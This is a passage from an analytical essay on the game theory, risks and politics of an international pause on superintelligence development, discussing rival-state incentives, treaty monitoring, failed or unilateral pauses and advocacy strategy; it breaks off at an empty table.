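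The result depends quite heavily on how much a pause lowers the risk. If the risk fell only to 30 per cent, holding back would beat rushing alone only if v were above 0.43. With v at 0.5, you would need to be 86 per cent confident that the rival would hold back too. But racing might be more dangerous when two countries do it. If each country's AI could destroy everyone independently, both would be safe only 20 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.4). Both rushing would then be worth 0.15 to you, less than the 0.2 you get by holding back alone, so holding back would be better whatever the rival does.

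Both governments also have to believe that AI is dangerous. A government might put the risk at 5 per cent if it builds first and 1 per cent after a pause. It would then match the other side's restraint only if v were above 0.92. Carlsmith admits that such a government may rush whatever the other side does and may not want a treaty, which would make the situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the argument in this section therefore depends on whether Washington and Beijing come to fear the technology as well as each other.

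*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, simplifies the test. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it, that side either wins or loses control, which is a disaster for everyone. Restraint is then the best answer to restraint when

chance of disaster > 1 / (1 + k),

where k is how many times worse disaster is than winning is good. If disaster is nine times as bad, a 10 per cent risk is enough. The post was answering a writer who had claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", which is true only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. In the comments on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader pointed out that winning might be worth a great deal to a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing. An elderly president might therefore accept a gamble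 that the country as a whole would refuse.

That formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose, because the post assumes that a pause keeps things as they are. But the harm from losing affects how much each side must trust the other. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. A state should then hold back if it is at least 44 per cent confident that its rival will too. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be at least 62 per cent confident.

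Confidence of this kind can disappear simply because people say it has. Carlsmith warns that if each side assumes the other will defect, both may do so, even if both would otherwise have kept to a pause. A little experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond more to each other than to the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants paired in a simple race. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took the player forward one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often participants played safe. They were more likely to make an unsafe move when their opponent had just made one, and also tended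 to do so when they were behind.

These findings were exploratory, and the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. Governments also have more time to think than the players did, and advisers to consult. Still, the experiment fits the stag hunt better than the idea that a frightening enough risk will by itself make everyone careful.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

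*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a self-interested state would want a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses may still reach superintelligence first, and would do so safely. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely scores 1, and losing to a safe rival scores 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states score −C.

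A state should answer a pause with a pause when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q / (1 − s) − 1.

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, which is 85 per cent. The boost from racing, B, is (1 − s)/σ. The σ stands for uncertainty about how to reach superintelligence and whether it is possible. More uncertainty makes cutting corners less useful. If two equal states are fairly certain of the route (σ = 0.1), racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. If σ is 0.2, racing raises it only to 68 per cent.

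The table uses their formulas to show how bad losing control must be, as a multiple of how good winning is, before a selfish state would pause. Unless the table gives other values, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1.

| State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Either of two equal rivals, with σ at 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
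| Either of two equal rivals, with W at 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning | Always | 1.4 |
| Laggard with a 12 per cent chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Equal rivals will race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, which Roussel and colleagues call preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the rivals are in a stag hunt (the researchers' term is trust), and above 8.9 each would pause whatever the other did. The last two rows show a problem that doesn't appear in the simpler examples. If losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader will pause and the laggard will race, because the laggard has little hope of winning unless it takes risks while the leader is being careful.

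If losing control means extinction, a multiple of 1.6 or even 3.6 doesn't seem hard to reach. But in this model, a pause removes the risk completely, whereas Carlsmith's pause leaves a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the two states agree on how bad a loss of control would be, choose only once, and stop competing when one of them succeeds. They acknowledge these limits, and add that a government may put winning the next election ahead of the country's long-term interest. They also expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more competitors.

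The model shows only that a selfish state could want a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues say the room for one looks limited but may be growing as people take the danger more seriously. Most of their evidence for this, such as open letters, polls and the creation of government safety institutes, comes from 2023 and 2024. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of those letters. Trump's and Gao Wen's statements in 2026 suggest that worry among experts and voters hasn't yet had much effect on the people who would have to agree to a pause.

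A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* doubted that China is racing to superintelligence at all. In the reader's view, China mostly wants cheap models that it can use widely in industry and social services, and the race is an American idea. If so, the United States has less reason to fear being overtaken while it holds back, though China could still decide to race.

Other models reach similar conclusions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests that states might cooperate when the dangers of the race build up over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that, instead of choosing only once, can speed up, slow down or stop at any time while watching each other's progress. A shared disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's AI exceeds what safety research can handle. The firms race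 if the danger is low and keep to a safe pace without a regulator if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms in their analysis care only about profit, so companies or governments that cared about everyone else's losses should find restraint easier. But restraint gets harder if a firm can hide a new model for some time before releasing it, because the firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

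### The case that a secret cheat would win

Hidden progress is at the centre of *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*. Its author gives four reasons why a pause would fail.

Cold War rivals could restrain each other because they expected to go on dealing with each other. The folk theorem in game theory is roughly that players who will meet again and again can sustain cooperation, because they would lose more later than they would gain by cheating now. The race to superintelligence, however, may end for good as soon as somebody wins, even if the winner isn't all-powerful. If AI passes some threshold beyond which its owner improves faster than anyone else can, the others will eventually have to give in, and nobody will be able to punish the owner for cheating.

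Cheating would also be hard to detect. Everyone would notice a nuclear attack within minutes, but a programme to build superintelligence might look like safety research or the development of some narrow tool until it succeeded. And a government can't work out how likely its rival is to cheat, because nothing like this has happened before.

The essay therefore uses minimax regret, a rule for choosing when you don't know the odds. You work out the most you could regret each option, then pick the one for which that regret is smallest. A government that pauses might end up permanently under its rival's control. One that cheats and gets caught might face sanctions or military strikes, which the essay treats as a limited loss, so the rule favours cheating. For the same reason, uncertainty is a reason to hurry, since a pause is safe only for a government that is almost certain its rival isn't cheating.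 The essay adds that cheating would be hard to give up because each bit of secret progress makes the next one easier.

If the race is a stag hunt, though, each side prefers restraint when it expects the other to hold back, so restraint doesn't depend on future punishment. The folk theorem then doesn't matter much, and a game that ends for good can still have an equilibrium in which nobody rushes. The essay's argument also requires the assumption that a side that cheats successfully wins something worth having.

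A reader disputed that assumption in the comments, arguing that the AI itself might win, leaving no human winner. A state that cheated would then share in the disaster, so a government that understood this would have no reason to build early. The author replied that the danger makes the prize uncertain but doesn't remove the problem of hidden cheating, since a rival that says it is using its chips for safety research may be building superintelligence with them. The author also worried that a pause would leave development to the reckless, because the people most willing to break it are the least likely to build safely.

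Including the danger to the cheat also undermines the argument from regret. When v is 0.5 in the worked example, your maximum regret is 0.15 from holding back, which occurs if the rival rushes, and 0.175 from rushing, which occurs if the rival would have held back, so minimax regret narrowly favours restraint. When v is 0.4, the two figures are 0.17 and 0.13, and the rule favours rushing. The rule therefore gives no general reason to cheat, and which choice it favours still depends on how bad it would be to lose control or to live under the rival.

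The argument from secrecy is stronger. A government that has no wish to cheat may still rush because it can't tell whether its rival is cheating. It needs some confidence that the rival is complying, though not always near-certainty, since 46 per cent was enough in one version of the example. Carlsmith is especially worried about research into better algorithms, which inspectors would struggle to detect. Even if both countries let inspectors count every chip, each might expect the other to keep improving its algorithms in secret and decide to do the same. That would limit how long a pause on chips could last, and fear of reaching the limit might lead governments to break the pause early or never sign.

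The same reader also noted that a pause could become harder to keep as it succeeds. Suppose safety research during the pause lowers the risk from building first from 50 to 30 per cent. With v at 0.5, being the only one to break the pause is now worth 0.7, while seeing it through is still worth 0.675. A government that kept to the pause out of fear may therefore be tempted to leave once it is less afraid, even though more research would make everyone safer. So it seems important to agree at the start on how a pause will end and who may build what afterwards.

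### How growing compute shortens the warning

Most of these examples treat a pause as a single choice, but a pause would last months or years, and cheating could get easier during that time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how quickly cheating might get easier.

Suppose one country is six months ahead of another in AI. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done, and this learning at first accounts for 81 per cent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and needs 12 months to catch up. The leader therefore has up to 12 months to notice that the follower is cheating and resume work.

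If both countries stop developing AI but keep installing chips, the gap between their AIs stays the same while their compute grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause, it has four times the compute it had at the beginning and catches up in 8.61 months. If it starts after two years, it needs only 5.74 months. The leader then has less than half as much warning as before, even though both countries kept their promises until then.

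Gan models how an agreement could end by assuming that two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats scores 3.2, unless it is caught in time for the other to respond, in which case both race and it scores 1. If the chance of being caught in time is about 32 per cent, a cheat can expect 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

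As the warning gets shorter, inspectors have to search harder to keep the chance of detection at 32 per cent, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because that is all it gains by cooperating instead of racing. With Gan's costs, 1.5 pays for enough monitoring only if the follower would need at least 6.89 months to catch up, and its catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9. By month 24, enough monitoring would cost each country 1.8, so both would rather race.

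Different terms or circumstances would change the date:

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which both would keep to the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
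| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matching safety research helps by making cooperation less dangerous, and so worth more to both countries, but it doesn't slow down a country that cheats. The main example assumes that the leader can restart immediately, so a government could also gain time by keeping its researchers and data centres ready. That might be awkward to negotiate, since preparing to restart quickly looks a lot like preparing to cheat.

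In this model, the clock runs only because compute keeps growing, so a treaty that froze each country's stock of chips would stop it. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, calls for building more compute as well as a five-year pause, so it would depend heavily on cheap monitoring and quick responses. A freeze on chips would require a greater sacrifice, because people would also give up the other uses of the additional chips.

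The month 18.9 figure depends on payoffs and a cost of monitoring that Gan chose for illustration, so it is not a forecast. In the example, being overtaken during the pause is also a serious defeat. In the same scenario, a leader that waited for the scheduled end of a three-year pause would still reach the most advanced AI first. Even with enough monitoring, a race remains an equilibrium too, so the countries could fail to agree to a pause. A 32 per cent chance of detection might deter a calculating government, but one that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three, which would not much reassure a rival that doubts the other side is calculating correctly.

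Deterrence also requires a government to be willing to race again after it catches a rival cheating. Gan's main example assumes less danger than the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. With that much danger at the start, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to race isn't credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

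In a stag hunt, by contrast, neither country would want to cheat, even if nobody were watching. Inspectors would serve to reassure each government about the other. Growing compute would matter mainly because it would leave a government less time to recover from misjudging the other's intentions.

A fairly short pause could still provide much of the benefit. On Gan's figures, a 12-month mutual pause with safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other country's AI. If it can't, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is still 79 per cent, mostly because the second country finishes its own, less safe AI. In that case, the two countries would need to agree on how to build the next systems as well as on when to stop.

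## How trying for a pause and failing could do harm

A campaign with little chance of success can do more harm than good if its failure raises the risk even slightly. People who want a pause therefore need to consider what might happen if they got only part of one. One government could stop while its rival carried on, a treaty could collapse after five years, or a legislature could pass the popular half of a plan and drop the rest. Some critics who take the danger seriously think these outcomes would be worse than never having tried.

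### When part of the best plan is worse than none

In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting as many of the others as possible isn't always the next best thing. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) gives the example of a cook who starts a chocolate cake and finds there is no chocolate. The cook should buy a cake or make something else rather than follow the rest of the recipe.

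Lipsey's own example was the customs union, a group of countries that drop tariffs on each other's goods but keep them on everyone else's. Suppose a country charges £5 on every pair of imported shoes. The cheapest foreign maker sells a pair for £10 and a neighbouring country sells one for £12, so with the tariff shoppers choose the £15 pair over the £17 pair. If the country drops the tariff for its neighbour alone, the neighbour's shoes cost £12 and shoppers switch to them. They save £3 a pair, but the government loses £5 in tax, so the country is £2 worse off. Dropping the tariff for everyone would have been better than keeping it for everyone or dropping it only for the neighbour.

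Partial compliance isn't always harmful. A country that stopped making CFCs protected the ozone layer a little, whatever other countries did. But if the United States held back on AI and China didn't stop too, that might do no good, because it might only change who builds superintelligence first. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem of the second best from economics to moral and political principles, but adds that the theorem's implications are more specific than people usually suppose. A critic of a pause still has to explain how carrying out part of the plan would make things worse.

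### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem using the case of Professor Procrastinate, which also appears in Estlund's work. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 version, about a book review, is well known, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith. A student asks the professor for comments on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes them, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but never writes them, the student will get no job. She could write the comments, but if she agreed, she never would.

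Actualists say she ought to decline, because what she would do affects what she ought to do. Possibilists say she ought to agree, because the best thing she can do is agree and then write the comments. Actualism seems to excuse her from a duty because she is lazy, but possibilism can require her to take a step that will lead to disaster. Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional duty to decline if she isn't going to write the comments. They can also accept that a friend should advise her to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares this to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to do so.

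*Probabilism*, which treats the future as open, gives a third answer based on probabilities. For instance, if a first-rate job is worth 10 to the student, a second-rate job 6 and no job 0, she should agree when she is more than 60 per cent likely to write the comments.

A state with a hostile rival differs somewhat from the professor, because the failure might not be its own. Possibilists care about what an agent can control, and the United States can't control China. If China would race regardless, actualists and possibilists should both judge a unilateral American pause by its consequences. They disagree when the United States itself would sign a treaty and then break it. An actualist would tell it not to sign, while a possibilist would say it ought to sign and keep its word. Even then, a president can't control whether the next president withdraws, so both would tell a president who expects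 a withdrawal to allow for it.

"We should do our part" is therefore a poor argument for pausing alone. A better one has to predict what the rival would do.

### Spending a lead too early

The researcher Carl Shulman argues that a close race leaves developers less room to make AI safe, because a leader with a rival just behind it may not dare to stop and investigate when its systems become dangerous. If the United States pauses early and alone, he says, China will catch up and the United States will lose some of its ability to pause later, when it matters most. Shulman supports agreements to shrink nuclear arsenals but wouldn't want NATO to destroy all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs, and he takes the same view of AI.

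The margin is not large. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months.

In an online exchange, a critic suggested three reasons a pause by the leader alone might not make the race closer. The rival might pull so far ahead that it has plenty of room to slow down, or see less need to hurry and pause too, or slow down because it had been copying the leader's models. Shulman thought the first two unlikely. He saw some truth in the third, but thought the gap would still shrink and most of the rival's slowing would come early, when it does less good.

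Suppose the leading country is 12 months ahead, and its government won't let the lead fall below six months in case it has misjudged its rival. That leaves six months for caution. Suppose also that a month of caution lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point now, because researchers can't learn much from today's weak systems, but by 3 points later. If each month of pausing uses up a month of the lead, using all six months now would cut the risk by 6 points, while saving them for later would cut it by 18.

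The table shows what happens if the rival also slows down during an early six-month pause, and if the government might not carry out the later pause it intends.

| Lead lost per month of pausing now | Months left for later | Total cut if the later pause is certain | Average cut if the later pause has an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 6 points | 6 points |
| Half a month | 3 | 15 points | 10.5 points |
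| A third of a month | 4 | 18 points | 12 points |
| None | 6 | 24 points | 15 points |
| No pause now | 6 | 18 points | 9 points |

If the later pause is certain, pausing now helps only if each month of pausing uses up less than a third of a month of lead. If the later pause is only as likely as not, the limit rises to two-thirds of a month. In Gan's example, a follower that had been learning from the leader needed 12 months to close a six-month gap, an average of half a month per month, though the gap closes faster at first. At that average rate, pausing now would hurt a government that was sure to pause again later but help one with an even chance of doing so.

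A government that says it will be careful later may, like Professor Procrastinate, never follow through. Saving the lead is useful only if the government eventually uses it for safety, and the temptation to keep going will be greatest when superintelligence is close. *AI pause*, a forum post in favour of stopping soon, makes the related point that nobody can stop AI at the moment it becomes dangerous, because stopping takes a while. It also suggests that pausing once would make a second pause much more likely, in which case the table understates the value of early pauses. But an early pause that caused a backlash would make a second one less likely.

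### Work that moves elsewhere

Nora Belrose argued against a pause in 2023, predicting that illegal labs would probably rent computers abroad, legal labs would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and governments outside the pause would see a chance to get ahead. Belrose also expected the least careful researchers to leave first. A pause could then slow AI development and still make AI more dangerous, because the people who continued working on it would be worse at keeping it safe.

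Later critics have made a similar argument. Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, warns that a single country that refuses to join a pause could become a haven for chips and investment. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* calls stopping alone unilateral disarmament and says it is a particularly bad idea for a country already under constant cyberattack.

This is a strong objection to an American pause that China ignores, since China already has the researchers, the companies and many of the chips. It is weaker against a pause that binds both countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that the chip factories that matter are in the United States, China or countries that depend on them, so the two governments could tell those factories to supply only licensed customers. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could also track down 98.5 per cent of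 existing chips. A would-be haven would then struggle to buy the chips it needed. It would also need time to build a data centre. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months.

Secret projects are still a worry. One of Plan A's authors estimates a roughly 20 per cent chance that such a project would overtake the deal, or get close enough to force the governments to act.

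### Faster racing after a failed deal

Plan A would hold back progress on algorithms while the world went on building chips, so if the deal broke down, the race would resume with far more compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that compute would grow a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes the runaway phase, when AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. A runaway phase that would last a year if it began in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Belrose raised a milder version of this worry in 2023, when the expected gain from cheaper chips over a ten-year pause was only 16-fold.

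Companies would also know about better algorithms that the deal had banned, and a cheat could start using them at once.

Plan A's remedy is to make the chips easy to destroy. America would put its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. If either country cheated, the other could destroy its data centres. Forethought doubts that it would, because the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could also stop China from destroying American data centres after America had cheated. The wronged country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and by then those might make up most of the economy.

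The alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. That would leave fewer chips for a sudden burst of AI development if the pause failed, but algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and the resulting AI might reason in ways that people can't read. Forethought leans towards starting this way because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to give them up.

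One Plan A author accepts that a slowdown can do net harm if it comes too early or is badly run, but puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent with a well-run ten-year deal, 50 per cent with a crude limit on compute, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. A co-author thinks an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously decaying within ten years. If a well-run deal failed half the time, and failure always led to disaster, the chance of a great future would still be about 48 per cent, more than twice the 20 per cent estimated for no slowdown.

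People who are more optimistic about AI should worry more about a failed deal. If the chance of a great future without a slowdown were 90 per cent, trying for a deal would be worthwhile only if the chance after a collapsed deal were still at least 85 per cent. Much of the disagreement over failed pauses is therefore about how dangerous AI is to begin with.

### A badly designed law

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt construction of new data centres in the United States. Leicht thinks a law like this could pass only with a broad coalition, including people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies. The people worried about extinction would be its weakest members and would lose most arguments over the details. Politicians facing an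 election would pass the domestic part and leave an international treaty for later, so the United States would stop alone.

Leicht also thinks the present situation is unusually favourable. Democracies control most of the supply chain, several private companies share the lead, and frontier AI requires enormous data centres that governments can see. An industry that regrouped after a pause might have none of these features.

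In *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a critic replies that a pause would give people time to make things better, whereas Leicht treats it as if it would change conditions at random. The critic expects the president to veto a unilateral pause or negotiate an international one instead. The critic also finds it odd to imagine a safety movement strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence its terms. A reader added that the bill already includes a ban on exporting advanced American chips to countries without comparable laws.

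Leicht had mentioned that ban and thought it inadequate, because supply chains can move and other countries already have chips. Replying to the critic, Leicht admitted that the reshuffling argument needed more work but doubted that officials would step in. They would have to be powerful enough to delay a popular law during long negotiations, yet not powerful or interested enough to kill it. That is a fair objection, but Leicht's own forecast also depends on a delicate balance, since it requires a movement that can get a very costly moratorium through Congress but can't protect the clauses that matter most for safety.

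Other critics expect the bill to achieve too little. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* argues that a temporary halt to construction would barely slow AI and could provoke a backlash against more important rules. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls a moratorium a tempting shortcut that wouldn't give the public control over how AI develops. Critics can't easily claim both that the law would barely slow AI and that it would give up America's lead. But even a law that barely slowed AI could use up the goodwill that a better one would need.

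### A pause that collapses or never ends

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, is concerned about the opposite failure, a pause that never ends. (He is not the Barnett who worked on MIRI's draft treaty.) Some moratoriums end quickly, as the one on recombinant DNA did, but others become bans. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. An AI pause might also become permanent, since nobody can prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. A longer pause would also mean a bigger jump in AI when it ended, which might make governments more afraid to lift it.

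Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, and that safe superintelligence would prevent all 60 million deaths a year. Launching at once would kill 1.6 billion people on average. A pause would have to last nearly 27 years before it led to as many deaths. If the risk started at 5 per cent, that would take less than seven years. An endless pause would therefore be a disaster for people now alive even if the danger was real, but a pause that overran by a few years would usually be better than none, unless the starting risk was low.

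Governments have little experience of planning how such an agreement should end. Finke looked at the main nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover what happens when one state wants to leave. The omission is understandable for a ban on biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe, but supporters of an AI pause generally want development to resume.

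Finke suggests a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, after four months' notice. Companies that expected the limits to lapse on a fixed date would spend the period preparing to race. An easy exit makes collapse more likely, but a treaty with no lawful exit may tempt a government to cheat or deter it from signing.

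The Plan A co-author's estimate of a 50 per cent chance of breakdown within ten years is equivalent to about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, a three-year pause would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting, and a 20-year pause would have a 25 per cent chance. Short pauses are less likely to collapse and less likely to do great harm by lasting longer than planned.

### Coercion and surveillance

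Even a pause that succeeded could, as Belrose warned, lead to permanent global tyranny.

Matthew Barnett argues that developers might eventually train human-level AI with 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, based on one estimate of how much computing the human brain does. In 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million, and the price keeps falling. Once small groups could afford it, governments enforcing a pause would have to monitor such groups everywhere, and might have to fight countries that refused to join. Bostrom once imagined a version of such a regime in which everyone would wear a tag around the neck that sends sound and video to monitoring stations.

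How soon governments would need anything like this depends on how fast AI gets cheaper. Matthew Barnett uses figures in which the price of computing halves every two to three years and better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months. (The second rate comes from computer vision and is very uncertain.) At those rates, the cost of a given result falls by about 70 per cent a year, so a project that needs $800 million worth of chips now would need $8 million worth in under four years and $80,000 worth in under eight. Inspectors could find the $800 million project by visiting large buildings, but they might have to search ordinary offices and homes to find the $80,000 one. A pause that also slowed research on chips and algorithms would delay this, though policing research would also restrict freedom.

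Supporters reply that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global police state. Finke notes that countries voluntarily accepted unprecedented international inspection when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Plan A would add auditors to restrictions on chip sales, some of which already exist. The author who estimated the plan's risks rejects surveillance of researchers, even though algorithms would leak without it. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would have inspectors interview scientists. How much freedom people would lose depends partly on how much cheating the designers are willing to risk.

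The record of arms control is less reassuring about small projects. The Biological Weapons Convention covers work that a fairly small laboratory can do, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. Arms control has not always been peaceful either. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over banned weapons that Iraq turned out not to have, and Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Existing treaties are good evidence that states can inspect large facilities without becoming tyrannies, which is roughly what a pause of a few years would need. They are much weaker evidence that states could safely enforce a ban lasting decades.

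Matthew Barnett says that people can read this objection as being about feasibility or about the harm a pause would do. If a world government could certainly impose a pause tomorrow using Bostrom's neck tags, nobody could call the pause infeasible, but the objection about tyranny would be stronger than ever. Barnett accepts that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but wants strong evidence of the danger before anyone builds such a state. That judgement about which outcome is worse doesn't depend on the odds of getting a treaty.

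Both critics and supporters can go wrong by conflating a pause that states accept freely, which may be unlikely, with one forced on them, which may be terrible. A critic makes this mistake by combining the low odds of a voluntary pause with the harms of a forced one. A supporter makes it by relying on force to improve the odds while still claiming the benefits of free agreement.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

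The case against stopping alone is strongest for a leading country whose rival won't slow down. That country would do better to save some of its lead so it can slow down later, if it will really do so. But if a single company such as Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google carried on, the United States would lose little of its lead over China, though the companies still racing might be less careful.

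PauseAI mainly wants a treaty, but its website has also said that individual countries can and should pause right now. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, gave two reasons for this. She expects a lone American pause to slow other countries, because they would have no American research to copy. The worked example suggests that this slowdown might be enough to justify an early pause, depending on its size and whether America would otherwise pause later. She also thinks every country and company has a moral duty not to make AI more dangerous, whatever the rest do. The harms described here don't refute that, but if one country's pause made a catastrophe more likely, that country would avoid doing wrong itself while putting everyone else at greater risk.

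The joint duty is easier to defend, since most of these harms come from one side pausing alone or from bad terms. It must be a duty to agree on a pause that can end, doesn't leave a huge stock of chips ready for a race, and can be enforced without spying on everybody. The possibility of a lone pause or a broken treaty doesn't count against the evaluative claim, but the threat of tyranny does if people would comply only under tyrannical force.

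Shulman rejects a lone American pause but supports an agreement between governments. By the same reasoning, he thinks campaigners should ask for the international agreement itself and be wary of intermediate goals that make success only slightly more likely but would leave the world much worse off if the agreement never came.

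## Whether to recommend a policy that will probably be refused

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not expect a warm reception for Plan A, their proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, because Congress was gridlocked and the United States and China distrusted each other. Kokotajlo told Axios in July 2026 that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that will probably not listen. That sounds right for a doctor advising a patient, but a little self-indulgent for a lobbyist, to whom the odds of refusal matter much more. The advocacy claim, that people with a public voice should call for a pause, applies to people in both roles.

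### Advisers, campaigners and negotiators

An adviser should say which option is best and, separately, how feasible it is. A doctor should tell a heavy smoker that quitting would do him the most good, even if she expects him to ignore her, and then explain what would help if he keeps smoking. If she mentions only nicotine patches because she thinks he will accept nothing else, he may leave believing that patches are as good as quitting. She should also warn him against any treatment that does harm when a patient abandons it halfway. The same worry applies to a pause that collapses.

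Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is mostly advice of this sort. *AI 2040* calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for" but gives it low odds of being adopted. Even if governments do adopt it, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of his 80,000 Hours Podcast interview. A politician who reads both sources knows what the project wants, how likely it thinks adoption is, and how much danger Kokotajlo thinks would remain.

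A campaigner can reasonably demand something that those in power will probably refuse, as long as making the demand does some good. Trade unionists called for an eight-hour day for decades before most workers got one. But a campaigner has to allow for the possibility that a government will grant only part of what she asks for.

Feasibility matters most to a negotiator, because she needs an offer that the other side can accept and her own side can keep. An American envoy who offers Beijing a ten-year pause that the Senate will never ratify wastes both sides' time and makes the next offer harder to believe.

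One person often does all three jobs. When the head of an AI company says that a pause is infeasible, he may be forecasting, arguing against a law or telling his rivals what he would agree to. Kokotajlo also works on smaller measures, which Rodriguez and Cox list as an "incremental wishlist" that includes tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the share of compute that companies use for research. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Someone can therefore recommend both the ideal policy and a feasible one in the same interview, though working on one leaves less time for the other.

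### What a campaign has to achieve

Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a pause from 5 to 6 per cent, and a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. On average, the campaign lowers the risk by 0.1 points. Now suppose it also irritates legislators who were considering whether to require outside audits of AI companies. Audits would cut the risk by 2 points, and the campaign lowers the chance that they are required from 50 to 45 per cent. This raises the risk by 0.1 points on average, so the campaign has no net effect on it.

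In general, a campaign does more good than harm when

Recommending a pause has a higher expected benefit than recommending a weaker measure if the resulting gain in the chance of a pause, multiplied by the benefit of a pause, is greater than the resulting loss in the chance of the weaker measure, multiplied by the benefit of that measure.

Here a pause is worth five times as much as audits, so for every percentage point a campaigner adds to the chance of a pause, she can lose up to five points on the chance of audits without reducing the expected benefit. The table shows how quickly the result changes.

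| Chance of a pause | Chance of audits | Average change in risk |
|---|---|---|
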